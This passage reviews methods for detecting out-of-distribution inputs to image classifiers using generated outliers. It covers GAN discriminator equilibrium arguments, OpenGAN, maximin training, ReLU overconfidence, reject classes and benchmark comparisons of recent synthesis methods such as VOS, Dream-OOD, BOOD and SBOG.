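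With CIFAR-10 as the training data and TinyImageNet as the outliers, plain softmax confidence accepted 41.1% of the outliers at the threshold that accepted 95% of genuine images. A discriminator trained only against the generator's imitations cut this to 17.9%. Adding the mismatched labels lowered it to 9.3%, adding the easy and hard outliers instead lowered it to 8.1%, and adding all of these lowered it to 5.0%. The first step, an ordinary GAN with labels, therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement. Because the experiment adds the easy and hard outliers together, it doesn't show how much the gradual increase in difficulty contributes.

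Pei and colleagues used a stronger network than Lee and colleagues, and its plain softmax confidence rejected 66.6% of LSUN images without a generator. At the same acceptance rate, Lee and colleagues' older network rejected 39.1% after joint training. Using a better classifier therefore helped more than adding the boundary generator.

Unlike the other methods, Pei and colleagues' method relies on the discriminator after training. This is risky in an ordinary GAN, because a perfect generator would make the discriminator output one half everywhere. The uniform points, shifted features and mismatched labels give the discriminator examples to reject even if the generator's imitations become perfect.

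## Why a successful generator can leave the detector useless

Using an ordinary GAN's discriminator as a detector is risky because its output depends on the generator as well as on the data. A short calculation gives the discriminator's best possible output for any given generator.

### The optimal discriminator

Let $p(x)$ be the density of the data and $q(x)$ the density of the generator's outputs. The GAN objective is then

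$$\int \big[\,p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]\,dx$$

Assume that the discriminator can take any value at one input regardless of its values at others. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* imagines a discriminator of this kind for its exercise on the derivation. No real network is this flexible, but the assumption lets us maximise the expression in brackets separately at each $x$. Its derivative with respect to $D(x)$ is $p/D - q/(1-D)$, which is positive for small $D$, negative for large $D$, and zero at

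$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

This result comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the paper that introduced GANs. Three examples:

| Data density $p$ | Generator density $q$ | Optimal output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

If training uses equal numbers of real and generated inputs, an output of 0.8 at a point means that 80% of the training inputs around it are real, not that such inputs are common. With $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.0001$, the output is 0.91, which is higher than in the first row even though real inputs are 200 times sparser there.

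The output would rank inputs by data density if $q$ were the same everywhere. With $q$ fixed at 0.05, the three outputs become 0.8, 0.5 and 0.17. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an ideal discriminator trained against uniform noise is equivalent, as a detector, to a perfect density model. They don't recommend training against noise, because a network that learns to tell photographs from noise may learn little about photographs of other classes. In a GAN, training moves $q$ towards $p$, and the closer it gets, the less the ratio varies from input to input.

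### The equilibrium argument

The case against using a finished discriminator as a detector has three premises:

1. The best discriminator outputs $p/(p+q)$ wherever either density is positive.
2. A perfect generator makes $q$ equal to $p$, so the best discriminator outputs one half on all data.
3. Where both densities are zero, the expression in brackets is zero whatever $D$ is, so the objective places no constraint on the output there.

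Scoring outliers below the data therefore does not improve a finished discriminator's objective. For example, if the data and generator densities are both zero at a photograph of a fox, outputs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for that photograph are equally good under the objective.

A perfect generator also achieves the best possible result on the GAN objective. Goodfellow and colleagues substitute the optimal discriminator into the objective and get $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p$ and $q$, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two are equal. The generator's best result is therefore $-\log 4$, or −1.39, as in the earlier example where the discriminator output 0.5 on both real and generated images. *Fictitious GAN* (2018) proves that this is still the only possible equilibrium even if each side can choose at random among several networks. The discriminator's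 constant output isn't caused by the logarithms in the objective, since *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) uses a different loss and its discriminator's output at equilibrium is also constant almost everywhere.

The third premise isn't needed in the toy problem with two Gaussian clouds. A Gaussian density is never exactly zero, so with a perfect generator the ideal detector outputs one half everywhere, even at (30, 0). Every comparison between a genuine input and an outlier is then a tie, and the AUROC is 50%.

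Dai and colleagues prove a related result for classifiers with a reject class. When the generator is perfect, a classifier that fits the labelled examples as well as possible but generalises badly can satisfy the whole objective as well as one that generalises well. Adding the same number to all $K$ class logits at an input leaves the relative probabilities of the classes unchanged, and that number can be chosen so that the exponentials of the logits sum to 1. The reject class has a logit of 0, whose exponential is also 1, so its probability is one half, which is optimal against a perfect generator. This result was their reason for preferring a complement generator.

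The equilibrium argument does not prove that a finished discriminator must fail. A network may learn early in training to give outliers low scores, and later training may not change those scores. But nothing in the objective would preserve this ability.

### Genuine inputs that look fake

An imperfect generator can damage the detector in a different way. Dai and colleagues point out that wherever $q > p > 0$, the optimal discriminator labels genuine inputs as fake. In the last row of the table, nine in ten training inputs around that point came from the generator, so labelling an input there as fake was usually correct during training. After training, the generator no longer supplies inputs, and the detector raises a false alarm on any in-distribution input there.

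Suppose that one in ten real dog photographs shows a black dog, and a generator produces flawless dog photographs but makes half of the dogs black. The optimal detector outputs 0.17 for black dogs (0.1/(0.1 + 0.5)) and 0.64 for other dogs (0.9/(0.9 + 0.5)). With a threshold of one half, it rejects every black dog, including the real ones.

Dai and colleagues mistakenly give the optimal probability of the fake class as $p/(p+q)$, which is the probability of the real class. The correct formula is $q/(p+q)$. In the first row of the table, where the data are four times as dense as the generator's outputs, their formula gives an 80% probability that an input is fake, while the correct one gives 20%. Their reasoning follows the correct formula, so this looks like a misprint and doesn't affect the conclusion.

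The practical harm from these false alarms is less clear. On handwritten digits, a generator trained by feature matching produced mostly realistic images. The density penalty lowered the highest log-probability of any generated digit from −297 to −659 but did not clearly reduce classification errors. On house numbers, the most probable generated image was less probable than about 90% of the real ones even without the penalty.

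### Keeping an earlier discriminator

In *OpenGAN*, Kong and Ramanan (2021) accept the equilibrium argument and use a discriminator from earlier in training. In their basic version, they train an ordinary GAN on the familiar classes for about 50 passes through the data and save copies of the discriminator along the way. They then test each copy on a validation set that includes real outliers and keep the one that best separates the outliers from familiar images. Neither the last discriminator nor the one with the lowest training error worked.

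They built one version of the GAN on pixels and another on features, the internal signals just before a trained classifier's output layer. One test used TinyImageNet, with 20 randomly chosen classes as familiar and the other 180 as outliers. The AUROC was 79.5% on pixels and 90.7% on features, compared with 57.7% for plain softmax confidence and 80.9% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

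These figures are probably too high, because Kong and Ramanan report them on the same validation images they used to choose the discriminator, and the best of 50 noisy results tends to be partly lucky. The outliers they used to choose it also came from the same 180 classes as the test outliers, which someone facing unknown outliers couldn't arrange.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. All 200 TinyImageNet classes were familiar, and the outliers came from CIFAR-10, house numbers, handwritten digits and Cityscapes street scenes. They used one outlier dataset to choose the discriminator and tested it on the others. With features as input, the AUROC averaged 98.0% over the twelve pairings of different datasets. An ordinary two-way classifier trained on the same outliers averaged 89.3%, so choosing with the outliers worked better than training on them. With pixels as input, the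 choice was less reliable. A discriminator chosen with CIFAR-10 images scored 55.0% on handwritten digits, while one chosen with house numbers scored 99.3%.

However, OpenGAN did very badly in an independent comparison. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the methods whose developers tuned them on test samples. The paper's own benchmark uses validation outliers from different classes than the test outliers. In the table below, "near" outliers resemble the training images and "far" ones differ more obviously. The Cityscapes row, from Kong and Ramanan, treats pixels outside 19 known categories as outliers.

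| Training data and outliers | Softmax confidence, AUROC | OpenGAN, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1% | 73.2% |
| Cityscapes | 72.1% | 70.9% |

In every row, OpenGAN performs worse than the detector that needs the least compute. Its results also vary widely between training runs. On the far outliers for CIFAR-10, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across three runs. A better implementation might close some of the gap, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a few validation outliers are enough to find a good discriminator.

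A perfect generator also probably doesn't explain why the late discriminators failed. In Kong and Ramanan's plots, the discriminators easily separated generated images from real ones, so $q$ was still far from $p$. Doing well at that task did not predict how well they detected outliers. Kong and Ramanan also blame unstable training, which fits these observations better. The third premise may matter more here than the second, because real outliers can lie where neither the data nor the generated images constrain the output.

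Choosing a discriminator with real outliers still counts as training without them in a narrow sense, because no outlier ever changes the network's weights, and picking one of 50 discriminators conveys less than six bits of information. But without the outliers there would be no way to know which discriminator to use. OpenGAN's basic version is better described as a method for when few outliers are available. On Cityscapes, where the available outliers were of the same kind as those in the test, it beat the two-way classifier when only about 10 images with outliers were available for training, but lost when there were 50. Kong and Ramanan warn that a biased validation set could "catastrophically hurt" the result.

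Their full version trains on real outliers as well as generated ones, and this does answer the equilibrium argument in part. Write $o(x)$ for the density of the real outliers, and $a$ and $b$ for the weights on the real and generated ones. The same derivation as before gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + a\,o(x) + b\,q(x)}$$

With a perfect generator, the detector's output is $1/(1+b)$ on the data and 0 on outliers that lie outside it. The detector can therefore still separate the data from the chosen outliers, but its output elsewhere is still unconstrained. On Cityscapes, the full version reached an AUROC of 88.5%, but the two-way classifier, which used the real outliers but no generated ones, already reached 86.1%.

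### Does a finite dataset prevent the equilibrium?

Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, reject the second premise. A training set is finite, while a generator typically spreads its outputs over a continuous region, so $q$ can never equal the distribution of the training examples that the discriminator sees. They argue that a discriminator trained to convergence therefore gives high scores to the training examples and low scores to inputs far from them.

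The premise does fail for finite data, but the result isn't necessarily a better detector. A completely flexible discriminator could output 1 on each training example and 0 on everything else, including genuine images it had never seen. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that fully optimising the discriminator on a finite dataset would result in overfitting. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) distinguishes the ideal discriminator from the "empirical" one that training on a finite dataset produces. The empirical discriminator needs some constraint to stop it from memorising the training examples.

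In Han and colleagues' theorem, a limit on slope does this. The theorem concerns the Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator may output any number but can't change by more than 1 per unit of distance. Training maximises its average output on the training examples minus its average output on generated inputs. On a generated input it should therefore be as low as the slope limit allows, which means

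$$D^*(x) = \max_i \big[\,D^*(x_i) - \|x - x_i\|\,\big]$$

where the $x_i$ are the training examples. If these all have the same score, the discriminator ranks inputs by their distance to the nearest training example, which is a sensible detector.

Suppose two training examples lie at 0 and 4 on a line, each with a score of 1, and a generator spreads its outputs evenly between 1 and 3. The score is then 0 at positions 1 and 3 and −1 at position 2. But the formula holds only where the generator produces outputs. At position 10, the slope limit allows any score from −5 to 7, so an input far from all the data could score higher than the training examples.

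Han and colleagues suggest that a similar principle should hold for other GANs, but they don't prove it. Their experiments also don't test the discriminator's output directly, because their detectors mostly measure how well a network can reconstruct an input, often combined with how much the discriminator's internal features change between the input and its reconstruction. Averaging over several generators and discriminators generally improved these detectors. Detectors that used a single GAN varied a great deal. On handwritten digits, two of them had average AUROCs of 79.9% and 49.6%, the second no better than guessing.

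Internal features can remain informative when the output is flat. Mao, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?*, note that a discriminator's last step reduces many features to one number. If that step adds two features, inputs with features (1, 1) and (3, −1) both get the output 2, although their features easily distinguish them. The equilibrium argument applies only to the output, so a detector that uses the features may still work. But Mao and colleagues' analysis shows only that the features may differ between inputs, and GAN training does not ensure that these differences reveal outliers.

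### Changing the order of play

The remaining reply is to change the order of optimization. In the GAN objective, $\min_G \max_D$, the discriminator is optimized against a given generator, so its outputs matter only where there are data or generated inputs. *Analyzing and Improving Generative Adversarial Training for Generative Modeling and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2020) studies the reverse order, $\max_D \min_q$, known as the maximin formulation. There, the discriminator's output over the whole space is fixed first, and an adversary then puts the generated inputs wherever that output is highest.

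To see the difference, suppose that the space contains only the training classes and foxes. The table shows the value of the objective, which the discriminator should make as high as possible, for three discriminators:

| Output on data | Output on foxes | Generated inputs already match the data | Adversary moves last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
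| 0.5 | 0.9 | −1.39 | −3.00 |

If the generator has already settled on the data, the detector can call a fox 90% likely to be real without lowering its objective. If the adversary moves last, it puts all its generated inputs on foxes, and the objective becomes log 0.5 + log 0.1, or −3.00. Making the detector move first therefore penalises high scores anywhere outside the data.

In general, if the discriminator's highest output anywhere is $m$, the adversary can hold the second term to $\log(1-m)$. The first term is at most $\log m$, which it reaches when the output is $m$ on all the data. The sum $\log m + \log(1-m)$ is highest at $m = 0.5$, so the best discriminator outputs one half on the data and at most one half elsewhere.

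The words "at most" allow a useless solution. The second row of the table is as good as the first, so a discriminator that outputs one half everywhere is also optimal, although it detects nothing. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal solution is "not very interesting" and rely on their training procedure to do better. In each round, they take starting points from some other distribution and move them to increase the discriminator's output until it reaches a peak. They then adjust the discriminator one step to lower its output at those points and raise it on real data. In each round of an idealised GAN, by contrast, the discriminator trains to convergence and the generated points take one small step.

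According to Yin and colleagues, this procedure removes every peak outside the data if the discriminator is flexible enough and the starting points cover the whole space. Their proof has a gap, because it assumes that the total output outside the data cannot decrease infinitely often if it is finite. It can if the decreases keep getting smaller, as in ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on. Their two-dimensional simulations support the claim, though. With starting points spread over the whole space, the only peak was on the data. With starting points in one corner, outputs above one half survived in places that the search never reached. However, the plotted outputs ranged only from about 0.499 to 0.500, which is enough for a ranking but leaves little margin for error.

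Covering the whole space is impractical for images. Yin and colleagues found that uniform noise was an ineffective source of starting points in high dimensions, so they used 80 Million Tiny Images, the dataset Hendrycks and colleagues used for outlier exposure. Yin and colleagues also limited the number of uphill steps, partly because the discriminator can memorise the training images if the search reaches them.

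The search still greatly improved detection when an attacker could alter each outlier slightly to raise its score. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the AUROC under attack was 7.1% without the search and 81.8% with a five-step search. With house numbers as the outliers, it rose from 1.0% to 91.8%. Both versions used the same collection of real images, so the gain came from the search.

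## Whether training near the data protects the space beyond

Nobody can fill the space of possible images with training outliers. Boundary methods therefore place them in a thin layer around the data and rely on the effect to spread. Lee and colleagues wrote that the influence of the boundary "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space". The argument has three premises:

1. The generated outliers reach every part of the layer around the data.
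2. The classifier lowers its confidence on them because they lie outside the data, and not because of some by-product of the way the generator makes them.
3. A classifier that has low confidence throughout the layer also has low confidence beyond it.

If all of these hold, the classifier has low confidence on every outlier, including kinds that no generator produced.

Lee and colleagues supported the idea that low confidence spreads outward with a two-dimensional demonstration. They trained a small network on two Gaussian classes inside a square running from −50 to 50 in each direction, and added 100 outliers. When they scattered the outliers over the whole square, the network remained overconfident near the classes. When they drew the outliers from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the network was confident only on the classes, and its confidence stayed low out to the edge of the larger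 square. Low confidence spread beyond the smaller square, but that square is not a thin layer around the classes, since it covers 16% of the larger one's area. In ten dimensions, a box with the same proportions would cover only 0.01% of the volume.

### Why confidence grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a very common type of network becomes confident far enough out in almost every direction. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

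A straight line leading away from the origin can't return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually stay in one. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one logit eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin.

Suppose the logits of two classes at distance $x$ are $0.3x$ and $0.1x$. The lead is $0.2x$, so the confidence is

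$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2x}}$$

The classifier's confidence is 0.88 at $x = 10$ and above 0.9999 at $x = 50$. Making the slopes almost equal only delays this rise. With slopes of 0.300 and 0.299, confidence reaches 0.88 at $x = 2{,}000$. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, also only delays it.

This depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also analyse networks whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. At points far from every training example, the bumps are all close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the confidence approaches $1/K$. They consider obtaining the same guarantee for ordinary neural networks an important open problem.

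The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are limited to the range from 0 to 1. To see how much this limit helps, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. After they clipped the pixel values back to the valid range, each network was still over 95% confident on more than 98% of the images.

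These networks had not trained on outliers, so the experiment does not test boundary training, but it does show that overconfidence can easily occur within the valid range. When Hein and colleagues trained on noise they had altered to raise confidence, the factor rose to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ for digits but only to 49.8 for house numbers.

### Just past the outliers

Boundary training rewards equal logits on the outliers. This does not directly control the slopes of the logits, because lines of any slope can meet at a point.

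In the toy problem, the dense part of the right-hand class ends at 5 on the horizontal axis. Suppose the training outliers are at 6, and after training the "right" logit exceeds the "left" logit by 4 at the edge of the class and equals it at the outliers. If the logits continue in a straight line, the difference reaches −4 at 7, where the network is 98% confident that the input belongs to the left class. For confidence to stay low, the difference would have to stop falling at the outliers and stay near zero beyond them, but there are no training examples beyond 6 to teach the network this.

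*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* tested the premise with two Gaussian classes centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). The training outliers were placed by hand, close around the classes, and the test outliers were drawn from the square between −50 and 50 on each axis. The network, which had the same design as the one in Lee and colleagues' demonstration, gave many distant outliers high confidence. Results were similar with different numbers of hidden units or input dimensions. Networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, had the same problem in a milder form. The problem disappeared when the training outliers came from the whole square.

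The two demonstrations differ on whether protection spreads beyond the training outliers, probably because of how far those outliers extended. Lee and colleagues' outliers filled a large square. The outliers in the other demonstration stayed close to the classes, where a boundary generator is supposed to put them, so that test is more relevant, though less favourable.

The paper's remedy is to give the classifier a reject class instead of training it to be unconfident. In the toy problem, suppose the reject logit is 4 below the "right" logit at the edge of the class and 4 above it at the outliers. If the logits continue in a straight line, the reject logit is 12 above at 7, so the extrapolation that made the other classifier fail now helps. The network still becomes extremely confident far from the data, as Hein and colleagues' theorem requires, but in the reject class. In the experiment,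 this classifier rejected the distant test outliers.

Training on outliers near the data does not guarantee that a detector will reject inputs further away. The network's function may bend again further out, and the network needs outliers on every side of each class. A classifier with a reject class trained on the complement generator's samples assigned the input (30, 0) to the right-hand class because the generator had filled only the gap between the classes. Lee and colleagues also tried a reject class and got worse results than with the confidence penalty. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers* suggests that their generated outliers may not have followed the boundary closely enough. Hendrycks and colleagues used varied real outliers and also got better results from training for low confidence than from a reject class. A reject class therefore looks like the better choice only when the outliers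 lie close to the data and surround it.

### How much boundary there is to cover

Even in two dimensions, the jointly trained GAN in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers* missed parts of the boundary, and its outputs varied too little to improve detection. Neither part of the generator's objective rewards covering the whole boundary. The confidence penalty is an average over the generated inputs, so it can be just as low when they all sit at one point as when they surround both classes. The discriminator discourages clustering because it can learn to recognise a cluster, but the generator can respond by moving the cluster elsewhere, a failure known as mode collapse. Although the cluster might eventually visit the whole boundary, the classifier trains only on the generator's current outputs, so nothing keeps its confidence low at places the generator has left.

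More dimensions make the task much harder. Imagine that the data fill a cube eight cells wide, and that one layer of cells surrounds it. The larger cube is ten cells wide, so in $d$ dimensions the layer contains $10^d - 8^d$ cells:

| Dimensions | Cells in the layer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 36 |
| 3 | 488 |
| 10 | about 8.9 billion |

Liao and colleagues used 100,000 generated images, which could occupy at most one in 89,000 of the cells in ten dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. Even if each dimension could only be dark or bright, the number of possible images would have 925 digits.

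The difficulty is smaller than the count suggests, because a network generalises from one cell to its neighbours and real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. But the number of training examples also limits how precisely anyone can locate the boundary. *Beyond Empirical Support* (Sun and Liu, 2026) proves a lower bound on the number of examples needed by methods that find sparse regions by measuring the distance to the nearest training examples. If the data vary in $m$ dimensions, halving the smallest distance such a method can resolve multiplies the bound by $2^m$, which is 1,024 in ten dimensions.

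Sun and Liu prefer a smoother measure of sparsity. The dimension does not appear in its bound, which depends on how well the data support the least supported candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1. If that value is 0.001, guaranteeing 1,000 candidates with 95% certainty takes about 21 million training examples. Sun and Liu acknowledge that the bound becomes loose in very sparse regions, which is where outliers are supposed to come from.

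Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, tried to construct out-of-distribution inputs that covered the space better. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The codes for handwritten digits had eight numbers, so changing them moves an image in at most eight independent directions. The remaining directions, at least 776 in the 784-dimensional pixel space, lead away from the surface on which the digits lie.

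One set of outliers came from moving real digits a random distance in one of these outward directions. The autoencoder produced the other set by decoding codes from the edge of each class, defined as an ellipsoid enclosing 95% of that class's training examples. Both procedures sample at random, so neither can collapse to a few outputs.

Vernekar and colleagues trained a classifier with a reject class on these outliers and compared it with Lee and colleagues' method. The thresholds accepted 95% of genuine digits:

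| Test outliers | Accepted by Lee and colleagues' method | Accepted by the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of clothing | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Handwritten letters | 31.0% | 1.6% |
| Printed letters | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| Points on a large sphere around the origin | 21.6% | 0.0% |

The points on the sphere included pixel values outside the valid range, so they test whether rejection extends beyond the space of valid images. The new method did much better on all of these, but it changed both the outliers and the training objective, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

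Training on real outliers can also fail to help a classifier reject other kinds. When Lee and colleagues used house numbers as the training outliers for CIFAR-10, the classifier learned to reject almost all of them but became worse at rejecting TinyImageNet images. Its AUROC on TinyImageNet, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, also fell from 39.6% to 31.8%. The share of LSUN scenes rejected fell from 14.0% to 10.5%, while the share of Gaussian noise images rejected barely changed, from 2.8% to 3.3%.

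Transfer did work with the roles swapped, when CIFAR-10 images were the training outliers for a house-number classifier. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles against many backgrounds, so perhaps the easiest way for a network to separate them from house numbers is to learn what digits look like.

### Learning the generator's style

Generated outliers may share a texture, a background or some other trace of how they were made. A detector that learns to recognise this trace can meet its training objective and still miss outliers from other sources.

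In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used an evolutionary algorithm to produce "fooling images", which look like noise or abstract patterns to people but are confidently assigned to some class by a classifier. They then retrained the classifier with fooling images as an additional class.

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated this on three networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The researchers used 12,000 fooling images for the added 1,001st class, 10,000 of them for training, and changed only the last layer of each network. They attacked the retrained networks again. Two of the attacks came from the 2015 work. One evolves each pixel separately, and the other evolves small networks that turn pixel coordinates into colours, which produces regular patterns.

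The remaining attack, SPOOF, is simpler. It starts with a black image, gives a random pixel a random value in one colour channel, and keeps the change if the classifier's confidence in a chosen class rises. On the original networks it reached a median confidence of at least 96.9% while changing less than 4% of the pixels. The table shows the median confidence across the 1,000 classes before and after retraining:

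| Network | Evolved patterns | Evolved pixels | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% → 84.0% | 99.9% → 99.7% | 96.9% → 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% → 60.1% | 79.5% → 2.6% | 98.0% → 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% → 75.4% | 99.5% → over 99.9% | 99.6% → over 99.9% |

Retraining stopped only one of the nine attacks. The last network, a vision transformer, isn't piecewise linear, so Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it, but it was the easiest to fool in most of the tests.

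This suggests that the networks learned to recognise particular fooling images rather than unfamiliar images in general, but there are other explanations. Gupta and colleagues gave SPOOF up to 150,000 attempts per class after retraining, compared with 50,000 before, and retraining the last layer could not change the features that layer relied on. The attacks also search for whatever the network still accepts, which is a much harder test than fresh images from the same generator. Finally, the experiment added fooling images only once, whereas a jointly trained generator could keep supplying new ones.

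Other results show that a detector can learn more than its generator's style. Vernekar and colleagues' outward moves mostly altered the background of the digits, yet their detector accepted only 1.6% of handwritten letters, which normally have the same plain background as digits. A detector that looked only for a disturbed background would have accepted many more.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on generated objects helps a detector find real ones. The researchers used a diffusion model to paint unusual objects into street scenes, then trained an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them, to recognize these objects as an extra class. On real photographs of obstacles on roads, it found 474 of 557 obstacles with 471 false alarms, while a detector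 trained without the painted objects found 142 with 144 false alarms. If the first detector had learned only the traces of digital painting, it would have missed the real obstacles.

The benefit varied with the test set. On web photographs of road anomalies, training with painted outliers cut the detector's false alarms from 6,772 to 1,222 but also slightly lowered the share of objects it found, from 61% to 57%. Both the painted outliers and the web photographs included animals, so some of the test objects may not have been entirely new to the detector.

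### Sampling without an opponent

Most later methods have dropped the jointly trained generator. They choose locations by a fixed rule and sample outliers there, which avoids mode collapse.

Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), which Du and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this in the classifier's feature space. As Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, describe it, VOS fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and draws outliers from its low-probability tails. It then trains the network to separate these from real features by their energy, which depends on the logits $z_k$:

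$$E = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

A learned function turns the energy into the logit of being in-distribution. If the function only reverses the energy's sign, the resulting probability is $S/(1+S)$, where $S$ is the sum of the exponentials of the class logits. A classifier with a reject logit fixed at 0 assigns exactly this probability to its real classes combined, so training on energy is closely related to adding a reject class. Training on energy can also push all the class logits down together, which the confidence penalty can't do because confidence doesn't change when they all fall by the same amount.

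Karzanov and Detyniecki object that the features of a class need not follow a Gaussian distribution. Their method finds the directions in which a class varies least and moves outwards from its centre along them. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A point 3 units from the centre is ordinary in the first direction but unusual in the second. The method measures this by dividing the squared distance by the variance in each direction, which gives 0.09 and 9.

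It places outliers where the result lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of held-out real data. For a perfect two-dimensional Gaussian, that range is 2.4 to 3.0 units along the narrow direction. Closer outliers would be hard to separate from real features, and the network would learn little from more distant ones because they would be too easy to separate.

VOS and the geometric method sample new outliers during training, so the outliers change with the classifier's features. Neither method trains a generator to fool the detector.

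The methods that produce images are even less responsive. Dream-OOD, from 2023, trains an image encoder whose features match a diffusion model's text embeddings, picks features in low-probability regions, and uses the diffusion model to turn them into images. Liao and colleagues' method, BOOD, instead uses a classifier's gradients to push features across a decision boundary, but it generates all the images before training the detector on them.

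Sun and Liu also generate their images in advance. Their method, SBOG, starts from the real features with the least support from the rest of the data and adds random changes. It keeps only candidates that lie in a sparse enough region and still match the name of their class, then gives those in the sparsest regions to a diffusion model. The match matters because a feature that leaves one class can easily end up in another. Without the matching requirement, the share of candidates that stayed with the intended class fell from 82% to 38%.

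*Learning to Explore* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a sampler that finds outliers for networks that classify graphs. The reward encourages movement into the gaps between clusters of training data, an entropy term encourages variety, and a sphere around all the data limits how far the search can go. This is much like a complement generator with its bounding set. But the reward depends on where the data are, not on the detector's errors, so the sampler is still not trained against the detector.

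### Results on matching benchmarks

Liao and colleagues and Sun and Liu report results for the same classifier architecture, training data and test sets. The table gives the average share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of genuine images, so lower is better. The row for softmax confidence comes from Liao and colleagues, and the rest are in Sun and Liu's comparison:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
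|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, no outliers | 80.2% | 48.1% |
| Lee and colleagues' generator | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| VOS | 74.0% | 49.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3% | 38.8% |
| BOOD | 10.7% | 35.4% |
| GOOD | 25.7% | 17.7% |
| SBOG | 12.4% | 15.3% |

The methods that use a diffusion model do best, by a wide margin. This is weak evidence against adversarial training, because the generators also differ in their training data. Lee and colleagues trained their GAN only on the classifier's training images, whereas a ready-made diffusion model has been trained on a vast collection of other pictures. The diffusion methods therefore resemble outlier exposure in that they use outside images, but indirectly, through a pretrained model. Liao and colleagues warn that BOOD may work less well on data that differ greatly from the diffusion model's training images.

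The figures aren't independent, either. Sun and Liu took the BOOD and GOOD results from earlier papers because no official code was available. Their figures for VOS, Dream-OOD and Lee and colleagues' generator on these datasets match Liao and colleagues' to two decimal places, so Sun and Liu probably copied those too.

Experiments that change only one part of a method give better evidence about where to place outliers. Liao and colleagues found that starting from randomly chosen features, instead of those nearest a decision boundary, raised the share of outliers the detector accepted on CIFAR-100 from 10.7% to 44.3%. When they chose the nearest features but did not push them across the boundary, the detector was trained to reject images that represented the genuine classes. It then accepted 99.6% of outliers, and its AUROC was 7.8%. Pushing features two steps past the boundary worked best,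 and pushing them further risked moving them into another class.

Sun and Liu ran a similar test on sensor readings and other time series, keeping an existing anomaly detector and replacing only its rule for making outliers. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct; a perfect detector scores 1. The average over five datasets was 0.34 with random outliers, 0.39 with outliers from sparse neighbourhoods and 0.43 with their own rule. Raising their sparsity threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 improved the score from 0.39 to 0.43, but raising it to 0.99 lowered the score to 0.38. Where the outliers are placed clearly matters, but on one dataset their version scored 0.13, while a detector that used no synthetic outliers scored 0.57.

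Karzanov and Detyniecki tested outliers that closely resemble the training data, such as unfamiliar dog breeds and defective versions of familiar products. The AUROCs below all use energy as the score for the classifiers without outliers, with VOS and with the geometric method:

| Data | No outliers | VOS | Dream-OOD | Geometric method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in unfamiliar colours | 85.6% | 94.7% | 96.0% | 99.5% |
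| Dog breeds | 88.4% | 99.3% | 79.0% | 99.6% |
| Defective products | 94.9% | 80.4% | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Eye diseases | 69.7% | 70.5% | 73.4% | 79.2% |

Training on synthetic outliers can therefore make a detector worse than training without them. This happened with VOS on defective products and with Dream-OOD on dog breeds. The geometric method improved every result without using a diffusion model, but the gain on defective products was less than one percentage point.

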